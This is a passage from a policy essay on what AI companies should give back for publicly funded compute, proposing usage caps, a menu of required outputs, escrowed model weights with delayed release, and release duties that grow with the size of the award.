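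The other problem is judging merit. A panel of scientists may rank a sound product plan below a clever idea that nobody will use, and the people who know enough to judge the plan often work for competitors. EuroHPC partly avoids this problem by letting winners of the European Innovation Council's accelerator challenges, which back promising start-ups, skip its evaluation and get priority. This saves time, but the panel that first chose the winners did so for other reasons and did not consider what the public would get in return for the computing time.

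A review for companies should be quick and score both the technical plan and the release plan. The most useful question is what people outside the company will be able to do at the end that they can't do now. The start-up above could answer it by offering its training logs and test results.

Paying companies don't need the full review. EuroHPC JU (2021) described open calls and peer review as "not applicable" to commercial access, which seems right if companies pay the market price and their hours are capped. If they pay less, they are receiving a public subsidy and should compete for it.

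### A cap on commercial time

EuroHPC's caps are simple, and they protect researchers without anyone having to judge whether a particular company deserves its hours.

A yearly percentage cap on company use protects researchers poorly when one training run can fill the machine. A company could stay within a 20% cap and still use every chip for ten weeks. Researchers' jobs would be stuck in the queue during that time, and some could miss conference deadlines.

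EuroHPC has a second limit that deals with this. Its Large Scale call, as copied by the funding directory Granted AI, sets a monthly maximum, so a large request has to be spread over enough months to stay under it. On MareNostrum 5 the maximum is 339,000 GPU-hours, or about 465 GPUs running continuously. The start-up's whole job would fit into nine days at that rate.

The monthly limit would make large models slow to train. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would take more than eight months under the limit, and the model would be going out of date before it was finished. A better rule might let a company book a large block of the machine for two or three weeks, at a time announced months ahead, and then give it no more compute for the rest of the quarter.

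Caps can also waste hours when demand is low. INCITE lets projects that have used up their award keep submitting jobs at lower priority. The operator of a public AI machine could do the same for companies and not count those hours towards the cap, since nobody else wanted them.

The Council of the EU has gone a little further for the gigafactories by requiring EuroHPC's board to correct any "significant imbalance" between types of user and their demand. To do that, the board must count the hours each type of user gets, and publishing the count would let others check whether it has done so.

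### A list of outputs agreed in advance

ALCC's partial release comes closest to a compromise in these cases. The company pays nothing and keeps its core secrets, while the public gets a defined part of the results. This suits simulation well because a firm can withhold the design and release the rest.

The same freedom lets a company training a model leave out the one output that others want. The company also knows far more than the laboratory's staff about which outputs are worth having, so it will win most negotiations about the list.

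A fixed menu would take away the negotiation. For an AI project it could include:

- scores on tests that the programme chooses, including the bad ones;
- training logs, with the failed runs;
- a description of the data, and the data themselves where the company may share them;
- the training code;
- a smaller model, trained the same way as the commercial one.

Each item would carry points, and each size of award would require a set number. A company that keeps its data secret could earn the points it needs with its code and logs. The smaller model is probably the most useful item, since outsiders could test it and build on it while the company sells the larger one.

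The programme should publish each company's choices and their due dates when it announces the award, which ALCC doesn't appear to do.

### Timed release, and depositing the weights

ESRF can release files automatically because it already holds them. In AI training, the weights pass through the operator's disks, but the company controls the weights and can delete them when it leaves.

The remedy is for the company to deposit the weights with the facility before the allocation ends. Software buyers have long used a similar arrangement, called escrow, in which a supplier leaves its source code with a third party in case the supplier goes out of business. No public AI programme described here appears to do this with models. The Genesis Mission's contracts come closest, but they give the government rights only to what the team delivers.

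The facility could name the model, the licence and the release date in the award letter, and hold back the last tenth of the hours until the company deposits its best version of the model so far, along with the software needed to run it. Staff would load the model, run a short test and check that the score matches the training logs, so that nobody can deposit a broken file. The company would then use the remaining hours and replace the file with the final version. The facility would publish a digital fingerprint of that file, which reveals nothing about the model but would show if anyone swapped the file later. On the release date, the facility would put the model online.

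Three years is too long an embargo for a general-purpose model. With a twelve-month embargo, the company would keep between half and three quarters of its lifetime earnings from the model, based on the first two rows of the table, and the public would still get a model worth using. For a niche model that holds its value, the panel could allow two years. The model should be released early if the company closes or stops offering it. Release should be delayed if a hazard panel like the one proposed for safety research decides that the weights are dangerous.

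A company could try to get around this by stopping early, depositing a mediocre model and finishing the training on rented chips. Some of this is unavoidable, because the last stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, usually takes far less computing than the first. It is tolerable because the public would get the result of the first stage, which it paid for, and the company would keep what it paid for itself.

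Security is a more serious objection. A store of unreleased models from dozens of companies would attract thieves, and a university computing centre may not be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service. But the weights have already been on the centre's machines for weeks, and the centre can keep the deposit offline. In Europe it would also have a legal duty to protect the weights, since the Council of the EU requires each EuroHPC centre's hosting agreement to cover the protection of trade secrets.

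### Taking back unused hours

ALCC's fixed dates for cutting unused allocations suit simulations, which use hours fairly steadily.

Training a model uses compute less evenly. The start-up might spend three months cleaning data, using almost no compute, and then need all 100,000 hours in a few weeks. A fixed cut would penalise it for preparing properly. The start-up might also launch a pointless run in the second month just to keep its hours, which would be worse than leaving them idle.

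In Britain's Innovator route, UKRI treated the first month as a trial for any team that hadn't already had a Gateway award, and released the full allocation only when the team had shown that its plan was feasible and would scale. A programme could extend this to the whole project by releasing some hours for a small test run, most of them once the test works, and the last tenth when the team deposits the model weights. If a team wasn't ready for the next stage, other users could have the hours in the meantime.

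Allocating compute in blocks also gives the operator leverage while the company still wants more, which the EU lacked once it had awarded its 2024 prizes. The Department of Energy's ALCC program has instead moved to longer awards, of up to three years, but a team must apply again each year to unlock the next one.

### Taking shares

It is too early to know whether the stakes that India and South Korea plan to take will pay off.

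Equity is a poor fit for small awards. If the start-up were worth $20 million, the state would get 1.4% of the company in exchange for the compute hours, and valuing the firm and drafting the agreement could cost a good part of what that stake is worth. Equity starts to make financial sense for the largest EuroHPC award, which was worth about $6.6 million at October's rental price.

Governments can avoid arguing over a company's valuation by taking a right to buy its shares later at a discount to the price in its next funding round. Ministers announced no such discount for Britain's rights of first refusal. The body that holds the shares should have no say in who gets compute next.

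An equity stake doesn't keep the model in the country. A European shareholder with 2% of Silo AI would have made some money when AMD bought the company, but couldn't have stopped the sale. A contract could address this more directly by requiring the company to repay the market price of its compute hours if a foreign buyer takes it over within, say, five years.

### Strict terms or loose ones

People who favour loose terms worry mainly that strict ones would drive away the strongest companies. At $2.74 an hour, the start-up could rent all the compute it needs for roughly the yearly cost of two engineers. If the public programme requires open weights, they argue, the strongest firms will train elsewhere, perhaps on an American cloud, and the government will lose the suppliers it built the machine to create. The remaining applicants will be companies whose models aren't worth selling, so the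 programme will have paid for open models that nobody wants. Open weights would also help the start-up's foreign rivals.

Opponents reply that loose terms turn a research budget into a subsidy that nobody voted for as such. Small companies may use 30% of EuroHPC's time free. On JUPITER alone, that is about 31 million GPU-hours a year, worth some $85 million at October's price. They could use all of it and keep every model they trained. Some would have trained the same models anyway, and nobody is checking which companies those are.

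The long queues for public AI compute in Britain, the EU and India seem to support setting strict conditions, because a programme with that many applicants can lose most of them and still fill its machine.

But the British companies were queuing for compute hours that came with no published duty to release anything, so their demand mostly shows that companies want free compute. The EU's applicants knew they could publish their findings and keep the model to themselves. Only the 2026 EU contest required open weights for a general-purpose model without that option, and its entry rules left so few companies eligible that we can infer little from it about the others.

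There is better evidence that openness need not ruin a company, since Domyn and Sarvam both attracted large investments after promising open models. But a firm like Cosine might well have refused the same terms, and nobody records the companies that never applied.

A programme could test quite cheaply how much companies value keeping their models by offering every winner a choice between the full allocation, with the weights deposited for release after a year, and a third of the hours, with the right to keep the model. If nearly all the best-ranked companies take the smaller award, supporters of looser terms are right about how much companies lose by releasing their models. If most take the larger one, the government has been giving away more than it needed to.

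Falling rental prices make it easier for companies to walk away from strict terms, but they also weaken the claim that start-ups can't manage without public help. The stakes are low for small jobs but much higher for a job of 2.4 million GPU-hours, because few start-ups can find $6.6 million for computing, and a government that pays it is entitled to ask for more than a report in return.

The duty to release should therefore grow with the award. A published report seems enough for awards of up to 50,000 GPU-hours. Above that, the company would choose from the menu, and from about 500,000 hours, worth some $1.4 million, it would deposit the weights or pay. These thresholds are guesses, and a programme should adjust them as rental prices change. The start-up with 100,000 hours would publish its logs and test scores and keep its model as a product to sell.
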